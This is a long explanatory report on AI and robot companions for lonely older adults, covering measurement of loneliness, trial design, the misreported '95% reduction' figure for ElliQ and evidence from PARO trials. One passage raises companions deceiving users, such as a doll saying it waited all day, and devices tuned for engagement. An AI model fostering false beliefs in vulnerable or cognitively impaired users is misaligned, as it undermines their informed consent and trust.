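# AI companions for isolated older adults: measuring benefit, judging deception and setting safeguards

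## Isolated older adults and the machines offered as company

Companions for older adults are machines and programs meant to keep isolated people company. Some look like a furry animal, a doll or a table lamp, and others are only a voice on the telephone. Families, care homes, health insurers and governments buy them. New York State had given away more than 31,000 robot pets by July 2024, according to Cahaba Media Group's *Paws-itive Companions*.

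Such programmes respond to two conditions that people often confuse. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and the ones they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of connections. Marvin Marcus, 83, lives in a Bronx care residence that schedules exercise classes, entertainment and games, so he is not isolated by a count of his contacts. But he told CBS News, in *AI companion helps Bronx senior living facility residents combat loneliness*, that people's eyes glaze over when he talks about sports in any detail.

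WHO's *Reducing social isolation and loneliness among older people* puts the share of older people who are lonely at about 11.8%. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) gives a higher rate, 17–21%, for people aged 13 to 29. More older people are isolated than lonely, but the data on isolation are poorer. One of these WHO pages puts isolation at one older person in four, and the other at up to one in three.

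Other estimates of loneliness are much higher. Chawla, Kunonga and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of loneliness amongst older people in high-income countries*, pooled 31 studies of people aged 60 and over and estimated that 28.5% were lonely. Meela, a New York company that sells a telephone companion, said at its launch that one in three American seniors was lonely. National wealth is unlikely to explain the gap, since WHO finds loneliness about half as common in rich countries as in poor ones. The studies probably asked different questions and used different cutoffs for loneliness.

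### Three overlapping groups of users

People who live alone are the main market for talking devices. In South Korea they made up 22.1% of the elderly in 2024, up from 16% in 2000, according to a Korea Herald report in Dawn. Entrepreneur's *'She Makes Me Laugh'* puts the share of American seniors living alone at 28%. People who live alone differ a good deal, and not all of them are lonely. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, that he keeps busy mowing his lawn and trimming his trees, and that a talking device fills some of the silence indoors. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that Bang Chun-ja, 78, of Yongin, fell into severe depression after back surgery and spent hours staring at the ceiling in pain. She has little contact with her daughter and says she prefers her talking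 doll to people.

Care-home residents are lonelier than older adults who live independently, even though they have staff and neighbours around them all day. *A Narrative Review of Loneliness and Brain Health in Older Adults* reports high loneliness in 22–42% of people in long-term care, against 10% of those living independently. The same review cites evidence that the loneliest older people are more likely than others to enter a nursing home within four years, so some residents were already lonely when they moved in, and the homes do not account for the whole difference.

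Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, reasoning and language that is severe enough to disrupt daily life. Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. Recent memories usually go first. A woman may forget a visit within the hour but still be able to describe the street she grew up on. Later in the illness, she may look for a husband who died years ago. Dementia also makes it harder to check a belief against other things one knows. Someone who is told at ten o'clock that the cat on her lap runs on batteries may agree, then ask at eleven who is going to feed it. It is then hard to know what she believes about the cat, or whether she ever consented to having it. Her answers to a questionnaire about how lonely she felt last week will not be much more reliable than what she says about the cat.

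Loneliness is also common among people with dementia. *Prevalence of loneliness and social isolation among individuals with mild cognitive impairment*, a 2025 paper that pools earlier studies, puts the rate at 42.7%. Some people with dementia live in care homes and others in their own homes, so this group overlaps with the other two. Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow in western Maryland with early-onset Alzheimer's disease, has a talking device beside her favourite chair, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*.

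### How the companions work

**Robot pets** sense touch, noise or light and respond with a limited set of movements and sounds, but they do not speak. The best known is PARO, a robotic baby harp seal. Takanori Shibata of AIST, a Japanese research institute, began work on animal robots in 1993 and brought the eighth generation of the seal to market in 2005, according to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019). It reacts to touch, speech and light by moving its head, blinking and playing recordings of real seal cries, according to Taipei Times (2018). American regulators certified PARO as a medical device in 2009, and some doctors prescribe it. Shibata reproduces a Texas prescription for a patient with depression to spend twenty minutes with the seal three times a week for three months.

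The Joy for All cats and dogs, made by the American company Ageless Innovation, are a simpler and much cheaper version of the idea. AARP puts their price at roughly $100–140 each. They look and sound like household pets and respond to touch. Ageless Innovation (2026) lists private homes, memory-care units, day programmes and hospitals among the places where they are used.

**Scripted and proactive devices** start conversations. A script is a stored line with a rule for when to play it. For example, when someone comes into the room in the morning, the device asks how they slept. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, went on sale in 2022. It resembles a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. Unlike an ordinary smart speaker, which waits for a command, ElliQ lights up and speaks unprompted, and Niemiec sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.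 It suggests stretching exercises, gives medication reminders, places calls to relatives, runs bingo games with hundreds of other users and shows pictures of distant places as virtual trips.

Hyodol, the doll that keeps Bang company, has a soft body and a childlike voice. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the startup behind it, wrote scripts for it based on interviews with older Koreans. Many of them had spent their lives providing for a family and felt empty once nobody needed them, so she gave the doll the character of a dependent grandchild. It asks its user to pat its head, hold its hand and share snacks with it, though it cannot eat. If the user has consented, the company passes recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain to welfare workers.

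**LLM companions** can hold open-ended conversations. A large language model (LLM) is a program that composes each reply piece by piece, using patterns it learned from vast amounts of text. Nobody reads a reply before the user hears it. Meela works over any telephone, with no app or new device. It calls residents at scheduled times, addresses them by name and refers to earlier calls. If a resident mentions a leg that keeps hurting, the software flags it for the care staff. The company does not allow it to give legal, financial or medical advice. PYMNTS's *AI Is Becoming the New Companion for Aging Americans* describes QuikTok, from the company CareYaya, which also runs on an ordinary telephone line and alerts families to signs of mental or cognitive change.

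Older people can also turn to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for conversation. *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, from the American National Council on Aging, separates these from dedicated companions, which add family calls, wellness prompts and similar functions. General chatbots don't usually connect users to a care worker.

The distinction between scripted devices and LLM companions has largely disappeared. Hyodol uses ChatGPT alongside Kim's scripts. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports that Intuition Robotics has moved ElliQ from pre-programmed routines to several LLMs. Findings about the older, scripted ElliQ may therefore not apply to the version agencies now distribute.

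### Who pays, and how many are in use

Much of the demand comes from institutions, though individuals and families also buy robot pets in shops and can subscribe to ElliQ directly. More than 20 American states have copied New York's robot-pet programme, and 15 American government agencies have deployed ElliQ. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports that in March 2026 Washington became the first state whose Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fully reimburses a talking robot. South Korean municipalities give dolls and robots to old people living alone. Meela sells mainly to care providers.

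Most usage figures come from the makers, and they are not all counts of the same thing. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) has the most recent figure for ElliQ, given only as "thousands of homes".

| Companion | Number | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARO | over 6,000 (2019) | seals in use, in more than 30 countries | AIST |
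| Joy for All | over 750,000 (2025) | all pets "adopted" to date | Ageless Innovation |
| ElliQ | thousands (2026) | American homes | Intuition Robotics |
| Hyodol | about 14,500 (2026) | dolls in use in South Korea | The Star |
| Meela | nearly 70 | residents in one pilot at a Bronx care home | CBS News |

The Joy for All total includes robot cats that are no longer used. Even after subtracting a generous estimate of those, robot pets far outnumber dedicated talking companions. General chatbots are harder to count because usage figures don't distinguish a widow who talks to ChatGPT for company from one who wants a recipe.

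### How to read a trial

Lonely people often become less lonely without any help, for example when a bad winter ends or a hip heals. Programmes tend to recruit people at a low point, so many participants would have improved anyway. A survey of users therefore cannot show whether ElliQ works, even though 93% of its users told Intuition Robotics that it helps reduce their loneliness.

A study that tracks only the companion's users lacks a **control group**: similar people who do not get the working companion, whose change over the same months researchers can compare with the users'. Whatever the control group receives instead is the comparator. If the comparator is ordinary care, any benefit from a robot seal may reflect its novelty and the researcher's visits as well as what its sensors and motors do. If the comparator is the same seal switched off, only the movement and sounds can explain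 a difference.

A **randomised trial** uses chance to decide who gets the companion. With enough participants, the two groups start out much alike, even in ways nobody measured, such as how often a neighbour drops in. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, that is good evidence that the companion caused the difference.

Randomising individuals works badly in a care home, because a robotic seal given to one resident is soon shared with others. Researchers therefore often run a **cluster-randomised trial**, which assigns whole homes or wards to one treatment or the other. This makes the results less precise. Residents of one home share staff, food and routines, so their scores resemble each other, and each extra resident adds less information than someone from another home would. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the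 number of residents per home and r measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 20 residents per home and an r of only 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so a trial of 400 people provides about as much information as one that randomised 205 people individually.

A **confidence interval** shows how far chance could have moved a result. Chawla and colleagues reported their 28.5% with a 95% interval of 23.9% to 33.2%. If researchers repeated such a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline than dementia, the 2025 pooling of studies put loneliness at 38.6%, but the interval ran from 3.7% to 73.5%, so the true figure is very uncertain. In a trial, the interval usually surrounds the difference between the two groups. If it includes zero, the companion may have had no effect, but the trial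 hasn't shown this, because the interval from a small trial may include both zero and a large benefit.

An **effect size** tells how big the difference is. Trials use many different questionnaires, so researchers often divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

effect size = (average of control group − average of companion group) ÷ standard deviation

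Suppose the control group averages 46 points on a loneliness scale and the companion group 44, with a standard deviation of 10. The effect size is 0.2, which is small by a common convention that counts 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average companion user is less lonely than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### The questions in dispute

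Zachary Palace, medical director of the Bronx residence where Marcus lives, reports less anxiety and depression among the residents who talk to Meela. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the Hyodol doll to Bang, has seen it ease depression among people living alone, but she worries that families may visit less once they feel a device is looking after their parents.

AI companions may deceive their users. When a user comes home, the Hyodol doll says "I waited for you all day", although a doll cannot wait for anyone. Intuition Robotics wants ElliQ never to claim to be human, yet Niemiec, who lives with one, says it is "like you have somebody living with you". If either user holds a false belief, we still have to ask whether the comfort excuses it.

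Dor Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, argues that one more year of independence at home is enough to make a device worthwhile and to lower the state's costs. Any savings depend on whether the device delays the move to a nursing home.

Skuler contrasts the monthly call that a good health provider makes with ElliQ's 45 contacts a day. That figure measures engagement, or how much people use a device, and it could be just as high for a device that did them no good. Meela's founder, Josh Sach, gives an example of a different aim, in which a caller says he has nothing to do today and the software mentions that bingo starts at two. If he goes, the call is shorter, and a company that measured its success in minutes of talk would count that as a loss.

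## Loneliness and how it is measured

An old man who sits silently in his armchair all afternoon may be lonely, isolated, depressed or bored, and a visitor cannot easily tell which. Depression is an illness in which low mood or a loss of interest lasts for weeks, often with poor sleep and appetite. Boredom is wanting something to occupy the mind and not finding it.

Loneliness, isolation, depression and boredom can each occur without the others. A widow who enjoys playing cards with her neighbours every afternoon may still be lonely because she has nobody to talk to about her husband. A beekeeper who speaks to two people a week is isolated, but he is neither lonely nor bored if he likes living that way and his bees keep him busy. A woman whose children visit daily may feel close to them and have plenty to do, yet be depressed and wake at four every morning convinced that she is worthless.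 A cheerful man with good friends can be bored all morning if he has a broken hip and his eyes are too weak for reading.

A machine that runs quizzes might suit the man with the hip but would do little for the widow. If a trial measures only general contentment, researchers may credit a companion with relieving loneliness when it relieved boredom. Researchers also sometimes blur the terms. The protocol *Telepresence Robot Intervention to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, for a study of a video-calling robot, uses a scale of perceived social support to assess isolation. The beekeeper speaks to only two people, but he could score very well on that scale if he trusts them.

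### Questionnaires

Most trials use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in the 1970s. A 2025 review, *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, covers nine studies, most of which used this scale or a variant. Respondents answer 20 questions with ratings from "never" (1 point) to "always" (4 points). Nine questions are about something pleasant, such as feeling part of a group of friends, and researchers reverse the points for those.

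| Measure | Sample item | Range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | How often do you feel that there is no one you can turn to? | 20–80 | more loneliness |
| UCLA, 3 items | How often do you feel left out? | 3–9 or 3–12 | more loneliness |
| De Jong Gierveld, 11 items | I experience a general sense of emptiness | 0–11 | more loneliness |
| Contact count | How often do you meet friends or neighbours? | contacts per month | more contact |
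| WHO-5 | I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | 0–25 | better well-being |
| Cohen-Mansfield, short form | Pacing or aimless wandering (rated by staff) | 14–70 | more agitation |

Some researchers offer three possible answers to each question on the three-item UCLA form, giving a range of 3–9, and others offer four, giving a range of 3–12. The choice affects who counts as lonely. Murayama and Takase, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, tested a talking robot on older people living alone in and around Tokyo, with human operators writing many of its replies. They admitted anyone who scored at least 6 on the 3–12 version. If the four answers match those of the long form, a person can qualify by answering "rarely" to all three questions, which ask about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. On the 3–9 version, a person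 can reach 6 by answering "some of the time" to all three.

The UCLA scale yields one total, which does not show what kind of company a person lacks. The Dutch sociologist Jenny de Jong Gierveld designed a scale that separates emotional loneliness, the lack of a close attachment, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. The card-playing widow would score high on emotional loneliness and low on social loneliness. The distinction is useful for judging companions because a robot might ease the sense of emptiness that one item measures but cannot supply the "plenty of people I can rely on" in another. The scale is coarse, however, because respondents can answer only "yes", "more or less" or "no", and the middle answer counts as lonely. Someone who improves from "yes" to "more or less" on the item about emptiness therefore keeps the same score.

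Counting a person's social contacts measures isolation. Murayama and Takase asked participants how often they met or telephoned friends and neighbours, asked the same about relatives outside the household, and converted the answers into a monthly total. This total leaves out the quality of the contact, so a daughter's daily phone calls add about thirty contacts a month even if every call is a quarrel.

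The WHO-5 is a well-being index with five statements about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 5. None of the statements mentions other people, so better sleep could raise someone's score without making them any less lonely.

Some of these measures can change without the others. In the Tokyo trial, loneliness and WHO-5 scores improved more among robot users than in the control group, while contacts and depression showed no clear difference. With only 68 participants at the end, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on either.

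### When people cannot answer for themselves

For people with advanced dementia, researchers rely on observed behaviour. The Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory lists behaviours such as pacing, screaming, hitting and repeatedly asking the same question. On the short form, care staff rate how often each of 14 behaviours occurred over the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 5 (several times an hour).

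This inventory measures agitation rather than loneliness. Pain, noise or a full bladder can cause agitation, and a resident who is withdrawn, or drowsy from a new drug, gets a good score. The ratings may also be inaccurate because staff rely on their memory of two weeks of shifts and usually know which residents have the robot.

Coding video avoids relying on memory. Researchers film a resident, divide the recording into short intervals and note whether she strokes the robot, smiles, speaks to a neighbour or shows distress in each one. A second person independently codes some of the same film, and the researchers check how far the two agree beyond chance. If both coders mark 90% of intervals "calm", they would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 91% agreement would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

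Video covers only the filmed minutes, though. A resident may smile at a robot seal for 15 minutes and be miserable all evening. In a large trial of PARO, coded video and staff ratings produced different results for agitation. Both could be right, because the video covered minutes and the ratings covered two weeks.

### How large a change matters

A difference between two groups can be too large to attribute to chance and still too small for anyone to notice in daily life. The minimal important difference is the smallest change that matters to a person. Researchers usually estimate it by having people fill in a scale twice and say whether they feel better. The threshold is the average change in score among those who say they feel "a little better".

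The UCLA scale has no generally accepted threshold for a meaningful change. Murayama and Takase assumed that 7 points would be meaningful, which is equivalent to moving one step, such as from "sometimes" to "rarely", on about a third of the questions. But they took that number from the effect of the PARO robot in a single earlier trial, and nobody had asked the users whether 7 points made a difference to them.

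The Tokyo result was smaller. Over four weeks, loneliness fell by 3.7 points among robot users and by 0.6 in the control group, a difference of 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9). That is fairly good evidence of some benefit, but the whole interval lies below the 7 points that the researchers had set as meaningful. On the WHO-5, the difference was 1.9 points out of 25, below the common rule-of-thumb threshold of 2.5.

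A fall of 3 points in one person's score means very little, because people do not answer the same way twice. The usual estimate of this error is:

error of one score = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Murayama and Takase found a reliability of 0.91 out of 1 and assumed a standard deviation of 10, which gives a standard error of 3 points for a single loneliness score. A change involves two scores, so its standard error is √2 times as large, and 95% of chance changes fall within 1.96 × √2 × 3, or about 8 points, in either direction. A drop from 50 to 46 in one person's score therefore doesn't show that the robot is working, because it could be due to chance. Group averages are steadier because individual errors partly cancel out.

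Staff ratings also don't always reflect how much a change matters. On the Cohen-Mansfield short form, a resident who used to scream every day and stops altogether improves by 3 points. A resident who paces, fidgets and repeats herself slightly less often can improve by the same amount, though most families would care far more about the screaming.

### Asking users about the robot

The best-known figures for ElliQ come from a different kind of questionnaire, the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I-7). Its short questions cover what the robot has done for the user's loneliness, health, mental activity and mood, with a final one about quality of life. Duke Today's *Could AI-Powered Robot Companions Combat Human Loneliness* (2023) names the scale's developers as Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist in Auckland, and two American physicians, Murali Doraiswamy and Samantha Boardman. All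 three, along with Dor Skuler of Intuition Robotics, helped write the published account of the ElliQ programmes, *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). The team chose CoBot-I-7 because they thought the alternatives were too complex and difficult for users to complete.

In a trial with the UCLA scale, participants answer the same questions before and after, none of which mentions a robot, and the researchers calculate the change. With CoBot-I-7, users must estimate the change themselves. They have to remember how lonely they were before the robot arrived, guess how lonely they would be now without it, and attribute the difference to the robot. A control group cannot answer such questions because its members have no robot.

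Question wording also makes some answers ambiguous. In the ElliQ survey, users said whether they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. A user who disagreed could have felt either no different or lonelier.

### The "95% reduction" in New York

The most widely repeated figure for any talking companion is a 95% reduction in loneliness with the robot ElliQ. It comes from a press release by the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and Intuition Robotics, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). NYSOFA had begun placing ElliQ with more than 800 older residents. Its head, Greg Olsen, repeated the figure the following month, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors but ElliQ isn't one-size-fits-all* (2023).

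Taken literally, the headline's 95% reduction would take a user who scored 50 on the UCLA scale, 30 points above the minimum, down to 21.5. To score that low, she would have to give the least lonely answer to nearly all 20 questions. Her 28.5-point drop would be about nine times the 3.1-point difference that the Tokyo trial found.

The 95% is the share of people who became less lonely, however small the change. Suppose 100 users start at 50 points, and 95 of them see their scores fall by one point while the other five stay the same. Then 95% would have become less lonely, but the average score would have fallen by only 0.95 points, about 3% of the way to the minimum.

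The share also depends on who answered. Two weeks after the press release, Andruszkiewicz (2023), in *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, gave figures for a larger survey. ElliQ had presented the questions to 278 users, 173 had completed them, and 95.9% of those 173 said that it reduced their loneliness. If it helped none of the people who did not answer, the share is much lower:

0.959 × 173 ≈ 166 people helped

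166 ÷ 278 ≈ 60%

If the robot helped all 105 people who did not answer, the share would be 97.5%. The true share could be anywhere in between, but it is probably below 95.9%, because Broadbent and colleagues report that people who answered had used the robot on more days than those who did not.

Their paper also gives a lower figure for the same 173 people, 80% of whom (about 138, or half of the 278) agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. The company's higher number probably includes milder answers. The paper's quality-of-life figure, for instance, rises from 74% to 90% when it includes people who answered "somewhat better".

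New York's own 95% figure comes from a sample of 107 users, some of whom were also among the 173. The state planned to deploy 834 robots, according to Fortune (2023), so the sample equals about an eighth of the planned number. Neither the press release nor the paper gives the number of New Yorkers who received the questions, so the state's response rate can't be calculated from them.

The ElliQ survey had no control group, and the published paper, which describes a survey of people who already had the robot, calls for randomised trials. Some accounts nevertheless make it sound like a randomised trial. Andruszkiewicz writes of a "randomized group of users", which at most means that the company chose at random whom to ask. Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, reports that the study had "randomized controls", but also quotes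 Broadbent saying that a randomised trial would be the next step, "half with ElliQ and half with something else".

People have kept repeating the claim despite these corrections. In February 2026, Entrepreneur reported that ElliQ was "reducing loneliness by 95%". In October 2026, the Sealy Center on Aging in Texas used the number while recruiting for its own study of the robot. Its article, *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), correctly presents the number as a share of participants and credits it to the company, but adds that it demonstrates ElliQ's effectiveness. Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024), who drew on the published paper, instead cite 80% in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*.

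### Why users' reports can run too high

People who expect a device to make them less lonely tend to notice the good days and credit the device for them. Murayama and Takase tried to limit this **expectation effect** by advertising daily conversation with a robot, without emphasizing loneliness, but participants inevitably knew whether they had received a robot.

Gratitude to the giver biases answers in the same direction. The older adults in the ElliQ programmes paid nothing for the robot, and the robot itself asked them the survey questions. A woman who calls it her friend may not want to tell it that it has failed to help, or she may worry that the state will take it back. In an earlier company survey, Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report*, no respondent disagreed that ElliQ made them feel less alone, so the question is of little use for telling a good companion from a mediocre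 one.

**Dropout** can inflate the measured benefit, because surveys of current users miss people who were disappointed and stopped. If 100 people receive a robot, 30 send it back within a month, and 63 of the remaining 70 say it helped, a survey of current users would report 90%, although the robot helped only 63 of the 100 who tried it. The ElliQ survey included only people who had used it for at least 30 days. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* is more informative because it compares people who kept a Hyodol doll with people who returned it.

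In Dutchess County, New York, case managers assess whether a resident is a good match for the ElliQ robot before the resident receives one, WAMC reports. This selection is sensible when robots are scarce, but it means the results do not apply to older people in general.

Novelty matters most in short studies. A new object gives its owner something to explore and to show visitors, but the interest may fade. The Tokyo trial lasted four weeks, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts beyond the first month. The ElliQ survey is stronger on this point because its respondents had been registered for more than nine months on average.

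A control group deals with some of these errors. Baycrest, a Canadian centre for the care of older people, registered a randomised trial of ElliQ with 54 participants, titled *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*. Half were to have the robot for eight weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. A waiting list accounts for changes that would have happened without the robot, such as a hip healing or winter ending. It doesn't account for expectation or gratitude, because the people on it know they haven't been given anything yet. To account for those, the control group needs to receive something they might also expect to help, such as a soft toy or a regular visitor.

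## Robot pets compared with soft toys and ordinary care

Some comparisons are harder tests of a robot pet than others. People receiving ordinary care may have nothing to do all afternoon. People given a soft toy have the same fur to stroke and the same visit from a researcher as those given a robot, and people seen by a friendly visitor have human company.

The right comparison depends on what the buyer could do instead. A care home with nothing planned for the afternoon needs to know whether a robot seal is better than no activity, while one that could buy soft toys needs to know what the seal's motors and sensors add.

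### The Queensland trial

The largest trial of a robot pet compared it with both a soft toy and ordinary care. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, enrolled 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes around Brisbane and randomised whole homes. Nine homes, with 138 residents, received the robot seal PARO. Ten homes, with 140 residents, received the same seal with its robotic features switched off. The other nine homes, with 137 residents, continued usual care.

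A research assistant handed each resident the seal three afternoons a week for ten weeks, repeated a short scripted introduction and let them use it however they liked for 15 minutes. In earlier trials someone had led the sessions, so nobody could tell whether the benefit came from the seal or the leader.

The assistants made a half-hour film of each resident before the trial began, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, after the sessions had ended. In the seal groups, half of each film came from just before the session and half from during it, and the researchers measured the change between the two. Coders noted how long residents looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. Care staff also rated agitation on the Cohen-Mansfield short form.

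The table gives effect sizes from the main analysis. "Unclear" means that the confidence interval included zero.

| Outcome | Working seal against switched-off seal | Working seal against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | no seal to look at | no seal to look at |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | no seal to talk to | no seal to talk to |
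| Pleasure | unclear | 0.20 more | unclear |
| Blank expression | unclear | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on video | unclear | 0.12 less | unclear |
| Agitation rated by staff | unclear | unclear | unclear |

The working seal held residents' attention much better than the switched-off one. Holding their attention has some value in homes where the films mostly showed people sitting, lying down, sleeping or walking aimlessly. The gains over usual care were small. With an effect size of 0.12, the average resident with a seal was calmer than about 55% of residents without one.

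### What the movement and sounds added

The trial found no clear advantage of the working seal over the switched-off one in mood or agitation, but it did not show that the two were equally good. On the agitation measure, the working seal beat usual care by 3.33 points and the switched-off seal beat it by 2.05, about 60% as much. For pleasure, the working seal's advantage over usual care was 1.12 points and the switched-off seal's was 0.32, less than 30% as much. When the two seals were compared directly, the difference in pleasure was 0.79 points in favour of the working seal, with an interval from −0.15 to 1.74, and the upper end is larger than the working seal's whole advantage over usual care. The robotics may therefore make residents happier, but even this trial was too imprecise to settle the question.

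Any such advantage probably fades. In a separate week-by-week analysis, the working seal produced clearly more pleasure than the switched-off one in week 1, with an effect size of 0.59, but not in weeks 5 or 10. Against usual care, the effect on pleasure fell from 0.78 to 0.60 and then to 0.35. Residents kept looking at the working seal more than the switched-off one, but looked at both less as the weeks passed. Five weeks after the sessions ended, almost no benefit remained.

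The staff ratings were a weak test. Many staff left the forms incomplete, and the paper gives changes in score for only 209 of the 415 residents. The researchers filled gaps with each resident's previous score, which can hide a real change. Ratings from the same home were also correlated (r = 0.068), so with about 15 residents per home, even 415 complete forms would have been about as informative as 214 from people randomised individually. The interval for the working seal against usual care ran from 5.8 points better to 2.0 points worse, so a useful benefit is still possible. However, the seal was present for only 90 minutes of the two weeks that staff rated.

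Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy can work well for people with dementia when money is short. An economic analysis of the same trial has to weigh these small differences against the price of the PARO seal. But the "plush toy" in the trial was an unpowered PARO, with the same fur and about the weight of a newborn baby. A light toy from a shop might soothe people less.

A Chinese trial was going to test the same question with LOVOT, a robot that can move around a room. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) describes a plan to compare an active LOVOT, which starts interactions, with a quiet one that sits still and responds only to touch, and with no robot. A later version of the RoSELL registration instead describes a comparison of personalised and standard robot sessions for 100 people at a community centre in Fuzhou. The trial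 is still under way and may no longer compare active and passive robots. The Queensland trial remains the main evidence on what the robotics add.

### Sessions that bring people together

Trials in which staff or researchers lead sessions have often reported larger benefits. Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, randomised residents of a rest home and hospital either to their normal activities or to hour-long group sessions with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks. Residents who attended the sessions became less lonely than those in the control group.

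The Australian and New Zealand trials registry (ANZCTR) has an entry that appears to be for this trial. It lists outings, quizzes and discussions as possible activities for the control group, which would make a tougher comparison than no activity. But it also lists quality of life as the primary outcome, the one on which the researchers meant to judge the robot. A trial that measures many outcomes is more likely to find a positive result by chance, so the finding on loneliness deserves less weight than if loneliness had been the primary outcome.

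*Digital bridges to social connection*, a 2025 review, combined two trials in long-term care, one of a robot seal and one of a robot cat. Compared with no treatment, the pets reduced loneliness by an effect size of 1.17, which would make the average resident with a pet less lonely than 88% of those without one. But the interval ran from 0.11 to 2.24, and at the lower end that figure would be only 54%. The two trials also gave very different results, so their average is a poor guide to what another home should expect.

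In Norway, Jøranson and colleagues tested group activities with PARO led by trained nurses. According to *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026), the most recent review to pool trials of care robots, agitation and depression were lower at follow-up than in the control group. The difference in agitation was 5.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0, so the true effect could be negligible or large. The Queensland benefits had mostly gone by follow-up. The nurses and the group setting may explain why the Norwegian benefits lasted longer, but the trial had no control group with the same nurse-led sessions without PARO, so this is unconfirmed.

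An earlier pilot by Moyle's team came closer to such a test by comparing PARO with a reading group. Nanowerk (2013) reported that PARO increased pleasure and reduced anxiety.

Petersen and colleagues' American trial of 61 people is harder to use. Other researchers cite it as evidence that PARO reduces anxiety and the need for psychiatric drugs and painkillers. But Kim and Jeon found that its abstract says scores on the anxiety and depression scales increased in the PARO group, while its conclusion says stress and anxiety decreased. Kim and Jeon assumed that the change was an improvement, then repeated their calculations without the trial.

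### A visitor as the comparator

*PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) compared PARO with human attention for hospital patients who had dementia, delirium (a sudden state of confusion, often caused by illness) or both. Forty-five patients had two one-hour visits with the robot seal, and 42 had two visits from a research assistant instead.

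Over 20 minutes, average agitation fell from 9.3 to 3.9 in the group with the PARO seal and from 9.4 to 7.0 in the control group, who spent the time with an assistant. Without the control group, researchers might have credited PARO with the full 5.4-point drop, although agitation fell by nearly half as much, 2.4 points, without it.

PARO still did better than the visitor for those 20 minutes, but the difference in agitation was no longer clear later in the hour. Pain scores were also lower with PARO on the first day, at 0.9 against 1.8 after an hour, but the groups did not differ on the second day. The seal may help a frightened patient through a short, difficult period, such as the wait for a scan, but the trial gives little reason to expect more than that.

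### More sessions or fewer

In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) randomised six Japanese group homes for people with dementia to one or three hours of PARO a week for a month. There was no group without a robot. Staff put the robotic seal on a table in the common room, announced that it was there and stepped in only when someone needed help reaching it or kept it to themselves.

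The main questionnaire covered 12 symptoms, such as agitation, apathy and disturbed sleep. Care staff rated the severity of each symptom (maximum total 36) and the burden it placed on them (maximum total 60). Among the 85 residents in the analysis, the burden score fell by 3.29 points more in the thrice-weekly group than in the once-weekly group (95% interval 0.32 to 6.26). Symptom severity fell by 1.98 points more, but the interval included no difference (−0.15 to 4.10). Inoue and colleagues call the difference in severity clinically meaningful and attribute its lack of statistical significance to the small sample. The pandemic had stopped the trial early, well short of the planned 147 residents.

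Some of the study's problems would have remained with a larger sample. The two groups started with quite different average burden scores, 9.5 in the once-weekly group and 5.8 in the thrice-weekly group. There were only six homes, so a new manager or a difficult resident in one of them could noticeably affect the result. Staff rated their own burden and could see how often the seal came out. PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the paper and is technical director of a company with an interest in the seal, though he took no part in choosing homes or in collecting and analysing the data.

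The once-weekly group hardly changed over the month. If the effect is real, an occasional session may be too little to help staff, and a home that buys one seal for many residents might get no benefit. But the trial cannot show whether three hours with PARO are better than three hours with a soft toy or in a singing group.

### Robot cats and dogs, and live ones

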